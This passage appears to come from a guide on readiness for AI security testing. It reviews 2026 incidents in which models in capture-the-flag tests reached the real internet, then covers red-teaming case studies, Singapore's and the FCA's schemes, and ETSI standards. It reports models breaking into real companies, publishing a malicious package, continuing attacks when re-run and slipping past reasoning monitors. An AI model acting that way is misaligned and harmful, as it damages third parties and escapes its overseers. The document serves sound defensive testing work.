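The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives an invented scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Developers often run them without the safeguards that block misuse in the released product, to find out what the model itself can do. This is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

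Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which its models left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems in six of them.

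Four of the six runs used an invented company whose name matched a real company's website. Claude attacked the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another run, it published a malicious package to a public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. In the sixth run, it scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

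The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines did have access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. By 30 July, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Irregular told OpenAI about a similar case on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) says the name of an invented target matched a real domain, and its model exploited the real website and used credentials it found to operate the site. Meta's model also broke into a real company that shared a name with a fictitious one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

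Google confirmed its incidents only after The Wall Street Journal reported them, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Bangla Mirror's *Gemini hacks 3 company's system during cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that Google's model, Gemini, guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two.

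| Developer | Disclosed in 2026 | When the tests ran | Real organisations entered | How the developer found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, and a fourth incident in September | The earliest in January | Three, plus those in the fourth incident | Reviewed its own records |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Not given | One | Irregular told it |
| Meta | 5 August | Not given | One | Irregular told it |
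| Google | 18 September | May | Three | Says it detected them in July |

The figures can't be added together, because models from different developers attacked the same real domain.

### Irregular's explanation and Anthropic's correction

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says all the disclosures concern one issue, which began in a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers normally check that an invented company name does not belong to a real business, but they missed a little-known domain. The instructions gave the model the target's name and its addresses inside the test network. Most runs stayed within that network, but in a handful the model went to the real domain, which it could reach because internet access was on.

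This doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which each incident came from a different scenario and only one involved a matching name. The open internet connection was the common cause of Anthropic's incidents, so a better name would have prevented only some of the attacks.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objects that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". Irregular did not say how many incidents there were. Woodward also points out that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, an obscure domain, and the possibility that somebody registers a matching domain after the test is designed. Irregular proposes checking names again before each run, which directly addresses only the last explanation.

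Irregular wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly before publishing its post. The post appeared in August, more than a month before Google's incidents became public, so anyone who relied on it would have undercounted the developers involved.

Anthropic's first account was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It found them while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and has agreed to investigate the incidents independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

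Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation, which said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now says its claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that the systems were real. It still thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

### Checking the environment by trial

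Irregular's customers could have discovered the open connection by trying to use it. Anthropic lists checking every internet path before the test as one of the missing safeguards. The tester and the customer should each log in to every machine in the test environment and try to reach an outside address, since each may assume that the other has already done so. They should also try an address that the machine is allowed to reach, because if both attempts fail, the check may be broken.

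Reading a sample of the records afterwards is a poor substitute. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

Methods for testing agents usually assume that the test environment can be trusted. *AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit an agent before release, and assumes that nobody has compromised the audit environment. Researchers studying something else can reasonably make that assumption, but an organisation about to run a test has to check it.

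The names used in a test need checking as well. Internet standards reserve the endings .test and .example, so nobody can ever register a real domain under them. Software package names need the same care. The invented company's instructions mentioned a package that did not exist in the public registry until Claude published one under that name. An unclaimed name is therefore safe only if the test environment can't reach the registry where somebody could claim it.

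Dummy credentials limit the harm if isolation fails. They should work only in the test copy, so that they are useless to an attacker or agent that takes them out of the environment. The tester can confirm this by trying each one on the live system, as with the pilot's credentials.

### Targets, stop conditions and logs

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents stated which systems Claude was allowed to attack. Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have used the internet if they had. A list of permitted targets belongs in the rules of engagement for human testers and in the instructions for any automated tool, and the firewall should enforce it.

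The rules of engagement also need stop conditions that end the test immediately. An agent's own judgement is not a reliable stop condition. Google says Gemini stopped by itself in all three cases, and the internal model in Anthropic's sixth run also stopped when it realised its target was real. But when Anthropic re-ran that model from earlier points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack.

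A person or a program outside the model has to be able to stop the test, and needs a clear signal for when to do so. Irregular says its logs were hard to monitor because hacking tests are full of activity that looks like an attack, and the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that experts CNBC consulted still thought monitoring could have caught the connection in time. If an environment is supposed to be isolated, any successful connection to the outside is a fault, whatever the model was doing.

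The alarm should also depend on network traffic, not on the model's explanations. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Python package incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

Logs remain useful long after a test. Anthropic found the January incident seven months later because it still had the transcripts. A commentary in SC Media, a security news site, proposes that the tester keep a dated record of every run, showing the environment version, actual network settings, targets, model and safeguards, and whether other customers shared any part of the set-up. A written promise that the environment is isolated can't replace this record, which is needed when the promise turns out to be false.

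### Who has to be told

During a test, the tester should tell the customer at once if anything leaves the agreed scope. The contract should specify who must tell any outside organisation affected. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July, three days after it had identified all the incidents, and was still trying to reach one of them on 30 July.

Using a contractor does not remove the customer's responsibility. Meta attributed the open connection to a misconfiguration by its contractor, Irregular, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Two days after Meta's disclosure, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to question Meta's containment, its detection of unusual activity, and how it authorised reduced safeguards for the test.

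Neither Meta nor Irregular could have authorised an attack on the real company. The Record notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws.

A customer also needs to hear about faults that the tester discovers later. According to a commentary in SC Media, most contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own engagement. The fault that Anthropic found also mattered to OpenAI, Meta and Google. Irregular told other developers, but a smaller customer whose contract did not require such notice could not count on being told.

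The commentary recommends that the duty cover any material fault in an environment that the customer's test used, even if the fault came to light in somebody else's test. It also recommends a right to have the tester check which of the customer's past runs were affected. Both are one columnist's proposals, and neither works if the tester has deleted its logs. The insurer's clause might read:

> If the testing firm finds a material fault in any environment, tool or shared service used in our test, it will tell us within two working days, even if it found the fault while working for another customer. It will identify which of our runs used the faulty set-up and give us the evidence it holds. This duty continues for two years after the test.

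### Realism and isolation

Irregular argues that tests sometimes need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a fully isolated test may understate what a model could help them do.

According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute left internet access on in an evaluation that began on 25 July, so that agents could download tools. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but did not specify how the agents could use the internet. The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actions included registering accounts with outside services.

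Monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. The institute had taken three days to notice the activity, but then contained it within about an hour. A spokesperson told The Record that the institute had found no harm. The institute's controls worked better than Irregular's because it knew the connection existed and was watching it, even though its environment was less isolated on paper.

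The insurer doesn't need open internet access, but its test copy can't be fully isolated because the model runs on another company's servers. An accurate entry therefore lists the outside addresses the test copy can reach and states that the firewall blocks the rest, instead of describing the test copy as isolated.

But blocking can hide a weakness. Suppose an injection makes the assistant's software send claim details to an outside address. The test copy's firewall stops it, and the tester may conclude that the attack failed, although it would succeed in production with a looser firewall. The insurer should log every blocked attempt and treat it as a finding. It can also give the test copy the same outgoing firewall rules as the live system, with dummy versions of the services behind them.

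Irregular's customers reduced model safeguards to measure underlying ability. The insurer wants to know how its live system behaves, so the test copy should use the same filters as production. If the tester wants an extra run without those filters, a named person at the insurer should approve it in writing.

### The risk of giving testers access

Testers work faster with source code, logs and credentials, but each of these creates another opportunity for theft. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, examined this problem in a 2026 report on outside access to advanced AI models. According to *Sigurnosno testiranje umjetne inteligencije postaje noćna mora*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Bug, RUSI found that developers, evaluators and governments define secure access differently. RUSI proposes an access risk matrix that compares types of access with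 the threats each creates.

RUSI is mainly concerned with models that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, but some of the largest risks it identifies are more ordinary, such as stolen or mishandled credentials, users with too many privileges, and access that nobody properly revokes. These risks apply equally to an insurer's test.

METR (2026) reports that outsiders tried to get into its systems twice that year. In March, attackers stole a key METR used to run public models. METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident. Later in 2026, OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other evaluators more valuable access, to unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

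The argument for such access is that outsiders can't find some failures without it. The insurer's tester needs much less, because read access to the source code and prompt logs is enough to check the connector. No tester needs permission to change either. Each credential should belong to a named tester and expire on the last day of the test.

### Testers who use AI

The insurer's tester may also use AI, which makes the Irregular cases more relevant to an ordinary security test. CREST, which accredits penetration testers, surveyed 26 firms that provide threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target an organisation, often on its live systems. It found that 81% of the firms used AI for more than experiments, according to Help Net Security's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*.

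Of the 26 firms, 92% said sending client information to an outside AI service requires the client's explicit approval, and 62% said the same of letting AI test autonomously. The survey asked which uses most clearly require approval, so the remaining 38% might still seek approval for autonomous testing. None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomous testing allows it, though one commercial provider does. Control of scope and confidentiality of client data were each among the top three risks for 68% of respondents.

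The survey covers only 26 firms and records testers' opinions rather than their practice, but the insurer still shouldn't assume that its testing firm will ask before using AI services. A tester who pastes prompt logs into an outside AI service sends the insurer's material to a company that isn't in the insurer's dependency register. If the tester uses an autonomous agent, the target list and stop conditions apply to it too. The insurer should therefore ask which AI services the tester uses and require approval for each.

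### The insurer's test conditions

The insurer builds its test copy with invented customers, for the reasons given in the section on data access. The copy needs to reach three outside services: the model host, the email service (through a separate account), and the payment processor's test service, which moves no money.

The first network trial fails. The connector's server can't reach the internet, which matches the register, but the payment program's server can reach any address. An engineer had opened that connection to install updates and forgotten to close it. The insurer closes it and repeats the trial on every machine.

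A check of the names also shows that one invented repair garage in the test letters has the same name and email domain as a real business, so the insurer gives every garage and solicitor an address ending in .example. The test customers need to receive email, so the insurer gives them mailboxes it owns.

| Condition | How it is checked | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The test copy reaches only the three outside services | Insurer and tester each try other addresses from every machine | Failed once, now passed |
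| No test name belongs to a real organisation | Insurer searches the letters and customer records for names and domains | One garage replaced |
| Credentials work only in the test copy | Tester tries each one on the live system | Passed |
| Targets are the assistant, connector, email program and payment program | Firewall enforces the list; rules of engagement exclude everything else | Agreed |
| Model version and filters match production | Insurer compares the two configurations | Passed |
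| The test stops if anything contacts an unlisted address, a real person's data appears, or an outsider receives a message | The lead tester and a named manager at the insurer can each disconnect the test copy | Rehearsed in four minutes |
| Logs of prompts, tool requests and network traffic are kept for two years | Tester records the set-up used for each run | Logging on |
| The tester reports incidents at once and later faults within two working days | Contract | Signed |
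| Tester's access ends with the test, and each AI service it uses needs approval | Insurer cancels the credentials and tries them afterwards | Due on the last day |

The insurer repeats the network trial every morning of the test and after any change to the test copy, because someone else may have a good reason to open a server, as the engineer who opened the payment server did.

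## Testing applications near launch: Singapore's assurance pilot and the UK regulator's live testing

In early 2025, 17 organisations let outside specialists test software they had built on generative AI. The tests were part of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, run by IMDA, the Singapore regulator that wrote the framework for agents, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. Most of the applications had already left the pilot stage, and "pilot" in the name refers to the testing scheme.

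The organisers matched the 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. About half of these 33 organisations came from Singapore and the rest from eight other places, including the UK, France and Taiwan. Changi Airport, Standard Chartered bank and Changi General Hospital took part. Each application had to be live or intended to go live, so proofs of concept did not qualify. The tester had to come from outside the deployer and test the whole application, including everything built around the model. One tester, Resaro, reports in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant* that the same model could pass or fail tests for invented facts depending on the prompt and subject matter.

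The AI Verify Foundation counts 16 of the 17 applications as already live, but seven were in beta or open only to selected users. The other nine were in full production, so their outside test came after launch. Twelve applications served staff, and 12 kept a person in the loop. Only three used a model to direct an agent. Most of the 17 therefore resembled the insurer's pilot assistant more than the production one, so they provide limited evidence about an agent that pays refunds.

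### How deployers and testers chose what to test

Each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the deployer and its tester tested some of them. Fifteen applications had tests for inaccurate or incomplete answers, nine for breaches of regulations or internal rules, and nine for harmful content. Only three had tests for security and three for improper disclosure of data. Testers used red teaming on seven applications, partly to look for harmful content.

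These priorities make sense for tools that summarise documents for employees, but they make the exercise much better evidence about testing reliability than about testing security. One of the exceptions was an internal knowledge bot at a high-tech manufacturer. The testing firm Vulcan tried to make the bot reveal confidential designs and its own system prompt, because a malicious employee could do real damage.

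Some pairs, such as PwC and Standard Chartered, took a published list of AI risks and scored each one for the application in question. Others started from the deployer's concerns. Fourtitude, which makes a customer-service chatbot for Malaysian public bodies and utilities, was worried about offending religious, cultural or racial sensitivities, so its tester wrote attacks aimed at those sensitivities. The AI Verify Foundation found that the second approach was often faster, but that the deployer might have to justify its choices afterwards.

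That shortcut has a larger drawback for a security test, because people can only name the risks they know about. Nobody at the insurer feared a leak of fraud investigators' notes until somebody listed what the connector's account could open. The insurer should draw up its tables of data and actions before asking anyone what worries them.

### Where the time went

Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, and a few spent hundreds, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. Deciding what to test and how took so long that little time remained for running the tests. Most testers used a few hundred cases. If none fails, that many cases can show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%.

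In a guest article in the report, a co-founder of Guardrails AI writes that catching a 0.01% failure with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. If the failures are independent, however, 10,000 prompts have only a 63% chance of producing one, and reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. The correction strengthens his conclusion that nobody can do this by brute force for every risk.

The testers reported these obstacles, some of which affected the same application.

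| Obstacle | Applications affected | What the deployer could settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or creating relevant test data | 13 | Whether testers get synthetic, masked or live data, and who prepares it |
| Slow or limited access through the API | 5 | A test copy that can handle the traffic |
| Confidentiality, privacy and security rules | 5 | Who may release data, system prompts and access |
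| No detailed record of steps inside the application | 4 | Logging of prompts, retrieved passages and tool requests |
| Scarce subject experts | 4 | Named experts with hours set aside |
| Different answers to the same input | 3 | Very little, because the tester has to repeat each case |

Confidentiality rules sometimes kept testers from accessing the application as well as its data and system prompts. Ten testers ran their own testing platforms, which they struggled to install inside a deployer's network in the time available. They could still test from outside the network if the application had an API they could reach or the deployer could share suitably protected records. In at least two cases, the deployer gave the tester access to a staging environment.

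Most of these are readiness failures, because the deployer could have dealt with them before the tester's time began. Signing a confidentiality agreement takes the same effort a month earlier, and signing it late may keep a testing team waiting. Responsibility for test data is shared, because only the deployer can supply realistic records, but inventing hostile ones is largely the tester's job. The AI Verify Foundation takes a more forgiving view, and tells organisations to expect trouble with test data in almost every project and to budget for it. That advice works best if the budget covers the weeks before the test as well as the test itself.

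Softserve, the tester at Changi General Hospital, could examine the intermediate steps. The hospital's application reads a patient's medical reports and recommends a schedule of follow-up checks. Softserve first compared the recommendations with a doctor's. It then added two checks inside the process, one on the facts the model extracted and one on the recommendation a fixed decision tree would give for those facts. Wrong facts mean the fault lies in reading the reports, while a wrong recommendation from correct facts means it comes later. The insurer's prompt logs will let its tester trace faults in the same way.

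### CheckMate: attacks on a fact-checking agent

CheckMate is a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages people forward to it on WhatsApp. An AI agent searches the web, opens pages or scans links until it is confident of a verdict, and the user receives a short note. By the time of the test, people had sent it more than 5,800 messages. Its most obvious attacker is a scammer who wants it to call a scam genuine.

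AI Verify Foundation's *CheckMate x Advai* (2025) describes how Advai, a British testing firm, attacked CheckMate. Advai looked for inaccurate verdicts in normal use, small changes to a message that would mislead the agent, and inputs that would bring down the service or make it produce harmful content. It sent its attacks through CheckMate's API and collected the logs and traces from a separate tool. Each test had an identifier that recorded the type of input, the aim and the repeat number, so Advai could see whether the same input gave different results.

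The testers began with 450 prompts, mostly from public collections of prompt injections. Human experts then wrote 386 more. In the last round, a model generated 380 prompts in the style of the experts' prompts, and repeats brought that round to 1,112 queries.

The public collections were a poor guide to the service's robustness because CheckMate's instructions and review steps made it behave differently from a general chatbot. Advai reports that the service resisted a variety of attacks and attributes much of this to its design, which reviews inputs and outputs separately, accepts a narrow range of input and doesn't hold a conversation. Scammers also have a harder task than most attackers, because a message altered enough to fool the agent may no longer fool the person it was written for. However, the case study doesn't give success rates, so readers can't tell how many of the experts' 386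 prompts worked.

The inputs in scope were the texts and images that users send, though Advai included 100 prompts from a public collection about indirect injection. CheckMate's agent also opens web pages, and a scammer controls the page that a scam links to. A data-access table like the insurer's would have listed web pages as a separate source that any outsider can write to, and Advai could then have built hostile pages to test the agent.

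Of Advai's 137 hours, 115 (84%) went to human evaluation, 16 to building the pipeline that generated prompts, and six to connecting to the system. CheckMate was already live, and both sides understood what could go wrong, which Advai says let the testing go smoothly. One well-prepared deployer can't show that preparation causes smooth tests, but the six hours of integration compare well with the obstacles that other testers reported.

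Knowing how the agent passed work from one step to the next also helped Advai refine its attacks, according to the AI Verify Foundation. Advai warns that revealing too much about a system's internal design makes the system easier to attack. A readiness record contains that information, so the insurer should give it to the tester but guard it as closely as a password list.

### AskMax: 27,000 prompts without a pass mark

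Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. One component filters incoming questions, another finds relevant airport information, a model writes a reply, and a final component reviews it. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) covers two separate tests of AskMax.

PRISM Eval, a Paris firm, used a tool that writes a hostile prompt, scores the reply and refines the next prompt. A language model in the tool scored replies from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. The airport and PRISM Eval chose six of the tool's 17 categories of harmful content. PRISM Eval then sent about 27,000 prompts to a staging copy of the production chatbot.

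This test was far larger than most in the exercise, but the industry has no agreed standard for judging its result. The tool reports the average number of steps needed to get an unacceptable reply, and there is no accepted figure for how many steps make a public chatbot robust enough. PRISM Eval compared AskMax with bare models on its own leaderboard, but the comparison is loose because AskMax has filters and a store of airport information. The airport ended up interpreting the results against its own expectations. The insurer has at least set the breach rates it will tolerate in advance, although those are also judgements.

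The 27,000 prompts also tested only what the chatbot would say, and none of the six categories covered leaked data or unauthorised actions. That may be the right choice for a chatbot that answers questions from curated airport information. An insurer that bought the same test for its production assistant would learn what the assistant would say but very little about its connector.

The chatbot's developer needed about a week to build, test and document a connection between the staging copy and PRISM Eval's tool. The airport's own team spent around 50 hours on preparation, coordination, support and reporting, and PRISM Eval spent about the same. Halfway through testing, PRISM Eval upgraded its platform, which broke the existing scripts, and they had to be adjusted before the remaining categories could run. The insurer can ask its tester not to change its tools during testing, just as the insurer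 freezes its own model version.

Guardrails AI ran the other test, which covered invented facts, toxic language and refusals to answer reasonable questions. It simulated about 100 conversations per topic in a copy of the application that held a snapshot of the live information, and used three automated judges. The judges needed three or four rounds of adjustment before their decisions matched what the airport wanted. To handle the traffic, the pair temporarily raised the limits on API requests. That does no harm in a test of accuracy, but in a security test it weakens one of the controls that slow an attacker down, so the readiness record should mention it.

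In a third case, closer to the insurer's, the firm Verify AI tested a public road-safety chatbot for a deployer that one table in the main report identifies only as an insurer. AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) lists risks including advice that contradicts official road rules, different answers to the same question, and prompt injection.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask for any of the test results. This probably made it easier for companies to volunteer, but the published lessons therefore rest on what deployers and testers chose to report. The testers also sell testing, so they had little reason to conclude that a client could manage without it.

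### The Starter Kit and the sandbox

IMDA turned these lessons into guidance. A 2025 draft covered four risks, and IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) covers five: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage, and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The kit is voluntary and focuses on applications that are complete but not yet live. An organisation identifies its risks and sets thresholds, tests the application's outputs and then its components, and decides whether the results meet the thresholds.

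IMDA does not set the thresholds itself, because a medical tool needs to be more accurate than an enquiry desk. It also declines to recommend a public benchmark for data leakage, because what can leak depends on which records the application can reach. The organisation has to find out what its system can read and then design its own test.

The Starter Kit covers applications that use a language model for text-based tasks, such as answering questions or summarising. The insurer's pilot assistant fits that description well, but the production assistant also issues refunds. The kit's list of five risks does not include harmful actions, which IMDA covers in its framework for agents, and it covers suppliers only briefly. An insurer that followed the kit alone would be reasonably well prepared for tests of data access and behavioural boundaries, but would still need its action table and dependency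 register.

In July 2025 Singapore's pilot became a continuing scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which added agents, data leakage and prompt injection (Siew, 2025, *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, detect prompt injections*). Participants must publish the risks they considered, how they tested, how they decided what counted as a good result, and how much effort the testing took. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the results themselves stay with the deployer and tester, and the scheme offers no certificate.

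AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) reports that the scheme had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* counts from February 2025, so the 30 appear to include the original 17 and 13 added over roughly a year. The new ones include a hiring agent and an accounting application that uses autonomous agents, alongside many chatbots. Singapore has also announced a programme to accredit AI testers and proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming that builds on the Starter Kit, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

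Google and three Singapore government agencies launched a separate trial of AI agents in August 2025 and published the outcome in May 2026. Rajah & Tann Asia's *AI Agents Sandbox* (2026) reports that the trial found strong potential for automation, but also risks in oversight, cybersecurity, privacy and governance.

### AI Live Testing in the UK

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, runs one scheme for firms experimenting with AI and another for firms about to use it with real customers. The first, the Supercharged Sandbox, provides computing power and synthetic data. The FCA's *AI Live Testing now open for applications* (2026) presents the second, AI Live Testing, as a way to overcome "POC paralysis", where proofs of concept never reach the market.

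The entry conditions in the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* amount to a short readiness test. A firm needs a developed proof of concept and plans to deploy it in the next few months. It must have identified the AI risks and done some testing, and it must be able to show how it would test the system live against clearly defined risks. The use also has to matter to financial services, so an internal marketing tool may not qualify.

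Accepted firms first discuss the system with the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, which tested CheckMate. The FCA and Advai then assess how well the firm's testing plans address its risks. Finally, the firm runs the system in the live market and monitors it, and the parties evaluate the findings together. The FCA may give a firm individual guidance, or waive or modify a rule for it.

The opening discussion covers the system's architecture, operational resilience, security and outsourcing, and the FCA lists threat modelling and cyber resilience among its topics "where relevant". But the entry conditions include only "some pre-deployment testing", not specifically a security test, and the FCA states that the scheme is not an audit, a technical certification or a check of compliance with other frameworks. FCA staff might well ask whether anyone had tested the insurer's assistant by attacking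 it, but the published conditions would not by themselves exclude it if nobody had. By then the assistant would be about to meet real customers, so the security test has to come before the application.

| | Singapore's sandbox | The FCA's AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | A specialist testing firm | The firm itself, with support from the FCA and Advai |
| Where | The deployer's or tester's environment | The live market, with real customers |
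| Security | Data disclosure and adversarial prompts are suggested risks | Discussed where relevant |
| Who sees the results | Deployer and tester | The firm, the FCA and Advai |
| Certificate | None | None |

The first group joined in October 2025 and consisted of Gain Credit, Homeprotect, NatWest, Monzo, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. The FCA (2026) later announced eight new firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, although one of the eight, Scottish Widows, was already in the first group. The second group is testing uses such as investment support, credit-score insights, money laundering checks and payments made by agents. These payments are the closest match to the insurer's refunds, and a published account of how the firm limited them would be useful.

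The FCA has not yet published an evaluation. Its terms of reference gave a date of towards the end of 2026, but FCA's *FS25/5* (2025), a web page that the regulator has since updated, now gives the first quarter of 2027. The FCA also plans a report on good and poor practice in AI. It was still gathering examples in June 2026 (FOW, 2026), and in July the law firm A&O Shearman expected the report later in the year (*Report issued by the Mills Review*, 2026). Until one of these appears, UK firms can prepare using the FCA's questions, but they have no findings from the firms that have already answered them.

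## What the standards require: ETSI EN 304 223, ISO/IEC 42001 and CREST's accreditation of testers

An organisation can enter Singapore's sandbox or the FCA's live testing without having hired anyone to attack its system. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is stricter because it requires testing before deployment. Following the standard is voluntary, but an organisation that claims to conform must meet every provision marked "shall". Provisions marked "should" are recommendations, and an organisation could ignore all of them and still conform.

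In 2024 the UK government consulted on a voluntary AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, and ETSI based a technical specification on that consultation, according to Cadzow in *Polish presidency AI workshop*. ETSI (2025) launched the specification in April 2025 with 13 principles and 72 trackable items, covering a system's life from design to disposal. The European standard of December 2025 keeps the 13 principles, and its definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code". The UK plans to update its Code to match the standard, according to Wired-Gov. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflict with it.

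Each provision applies to one or more roles. Developers create or adapt an AI system, System Operators deploy it, and Data Custodians control access to its data. The insurer has all three roles because it built the assistant on another company's model, runs it, and decides who may read its claim files. If it had bought a finished assistant, several provisions would apply only to the supplier.

### The readiness criteria in the standard

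| Criterion | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Intended use suits the sensitivity of the training data (5.1.2-5). Access to data sources goes no further than the system needs (5.1.2-6) | Developers check that the Data Custodian's controls exist (5.1.4-4) | Who can write to each source |
| Permitted actions | Permissions on other systems go no further than the system needs, and somebody assesses their risk (5.1.2-6) | The operator can restore a known good state (5.2.1-3.1) | Whether software outside the model enforces each limit |
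| Behavioural boundaries | The design withstands adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2) | Users know the prohibited uses (5.1.4-5). Documents state scope, limitations and guardrails (5.2.4-1.1) | Evidence of a breach, and a tolerated rate |
| Third-party dependencies | Inventory (5.2.1-1). Due diligence on components and providers (5.1.2-4, 5.1.2-7). Written reasons for using weak components (5.2.3-2). Fresh evaluation of models (5.2.3-3) | Providers follow the standard too (5.1.2-7) | Who may authorise testing of each part |
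| Test conditions | Separate environments for development and model tuning (5.2.2-3) | None | Whether the test copy is isolated and matches production |

The provision on data sensitivity covers only the data used to train the system. The insurer trained nothing, and its sensitive data reaches the model through the prompt, so it could meet this provision even if its connector could open all of the fraud investigators' notes. The provision on permissions would address that problem, because it covers data sources as well as other systems.

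A strict reading of the permissions provision would also rule out a £200 refund limit set only in the system prompt, because the payment program would still accept larger refunds than the assistant needs to make. ETSI doesn't say this explicitly, and an assessor might accept the instruction as a limit.

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) suggests that an organisation list every integration it plans and the permissions each would have, then ask a security specialist what harm they could do with them. It also recommends considering what happens if the system uses its integrations in the wrong order. Doing so could have revealed the insurer's email problem, in which the assistant changes a customer's address and then sends her claim details to the new address.

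The standard requires operators to create and test a recovery plan but only recommends that they be able to restore a known good state. That split is odd, because Lemkin and Crane both needed to restore data. The standard also only recommends building in human oversight, but it requires an organisation that relies on oversight to control a risk to verify that it works. The insurer relies on claims staff to approve refunds over £50, so it must verify that their oversight works.

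Behavioural boundaries get the weakest coverage. A list of prohibited uses tells customers what not to do with the assistant, so it gives a tester no limit on the assistant's own behaviour to test. A description of the guardrails comes closer, but the standard only recommends one, and the provision doesn't call for a measure of failure. The one firm requirement is that systems withstand adversarial attacks. If David C is right about prompt injection, no assistant built on a language model could meet that requirement literally. ETSI accepts elsewhere in the standard that a higher level of risk will remain whatever controls an organisation applies. But it doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, so an assessor could not tell from the standard whether one breach in 1,000 attempts would pass.

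The rules on suppliers are much firmer. The inventory has to include how assets connect, so a company that followed the standard would have recorded Drift's link to Salesforce. An organisation also has to re-evaluate a released model before using it, so it can't rely on the developer's published injection rates. If it chooses a poorly documented or secured component, it has to justify the choice, add controls and share the documentation with end-users. The insurer's end-users include all its customers, so it would have to explain the weakness without showing an attacker how to exploit it.

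None of the provisions in ETSI EN 304 223 requires anyone to check the environment in which a security test runs. ETSI published the standard about seven months before the Irregular incidents came to light, and a future version could add such a check.

### A required test with no entry conditions

Under provision 5.2.5-2, the System Operator must test the system before deploying it, with support from the Developer. A separate provision requires Developers to put everything they release through a security assessment. The standard only recommends independent testers with relevant skills, so the insurer would still conform if its own engineers tested the assistant they built.

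The standard also doesn't require an organisation to finish its preparation before the test. The insurer could test the assistant in May, before anyone had fully described the system, then complete its inventory in June and launch in July without breaking any provision.

ETSI arranged the standard in phases, with design and development before deployment, so a team that worked through them in order would have most of the documents in time. But an assistant that grows out of a pilot may not follow that order, because people are already using it when somebody first asks what its database account can access.

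The standard doesn't define "deployed", so it is unclear whether the insurer's pilot counts as a deployment. It may, because the standard treats employees who use an AI system as end-users, and 40 staff are using the assistant in the pilot. If the pilot is a deployment, the required test was due before it began, when the assistant could only draft text. The move to production would then be an update, and the standard only recommends testing after an update. If the pilot is not a deployment, the test is due just before production, when it is most useful. The insurer can avoid the ambiguity by stating in its own rules that going live counts as deployment.

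ETSI's guide recommends that organisations require a completed threat model, which is an analysis of likely attacks and the defences against them, before they approve a deployment. It also recommends basing the scope of the security test on the threats identified. In its chatbot example, the threat model includes the risk of injections in uploaded PDFs, so the testers concentrate on those.

This links preparation, testing and approval, but the condition applies to the deployment, so a team could still start testing with a half-finished threat model. A threat model can also be inaccurate. The insurer's, for example, would probably have shown a connector that could only read records before the insurer checked. The guide is also only advisory, and it treats the approval step as unsuitable for small organisations, recommending reusable templates for them instead.

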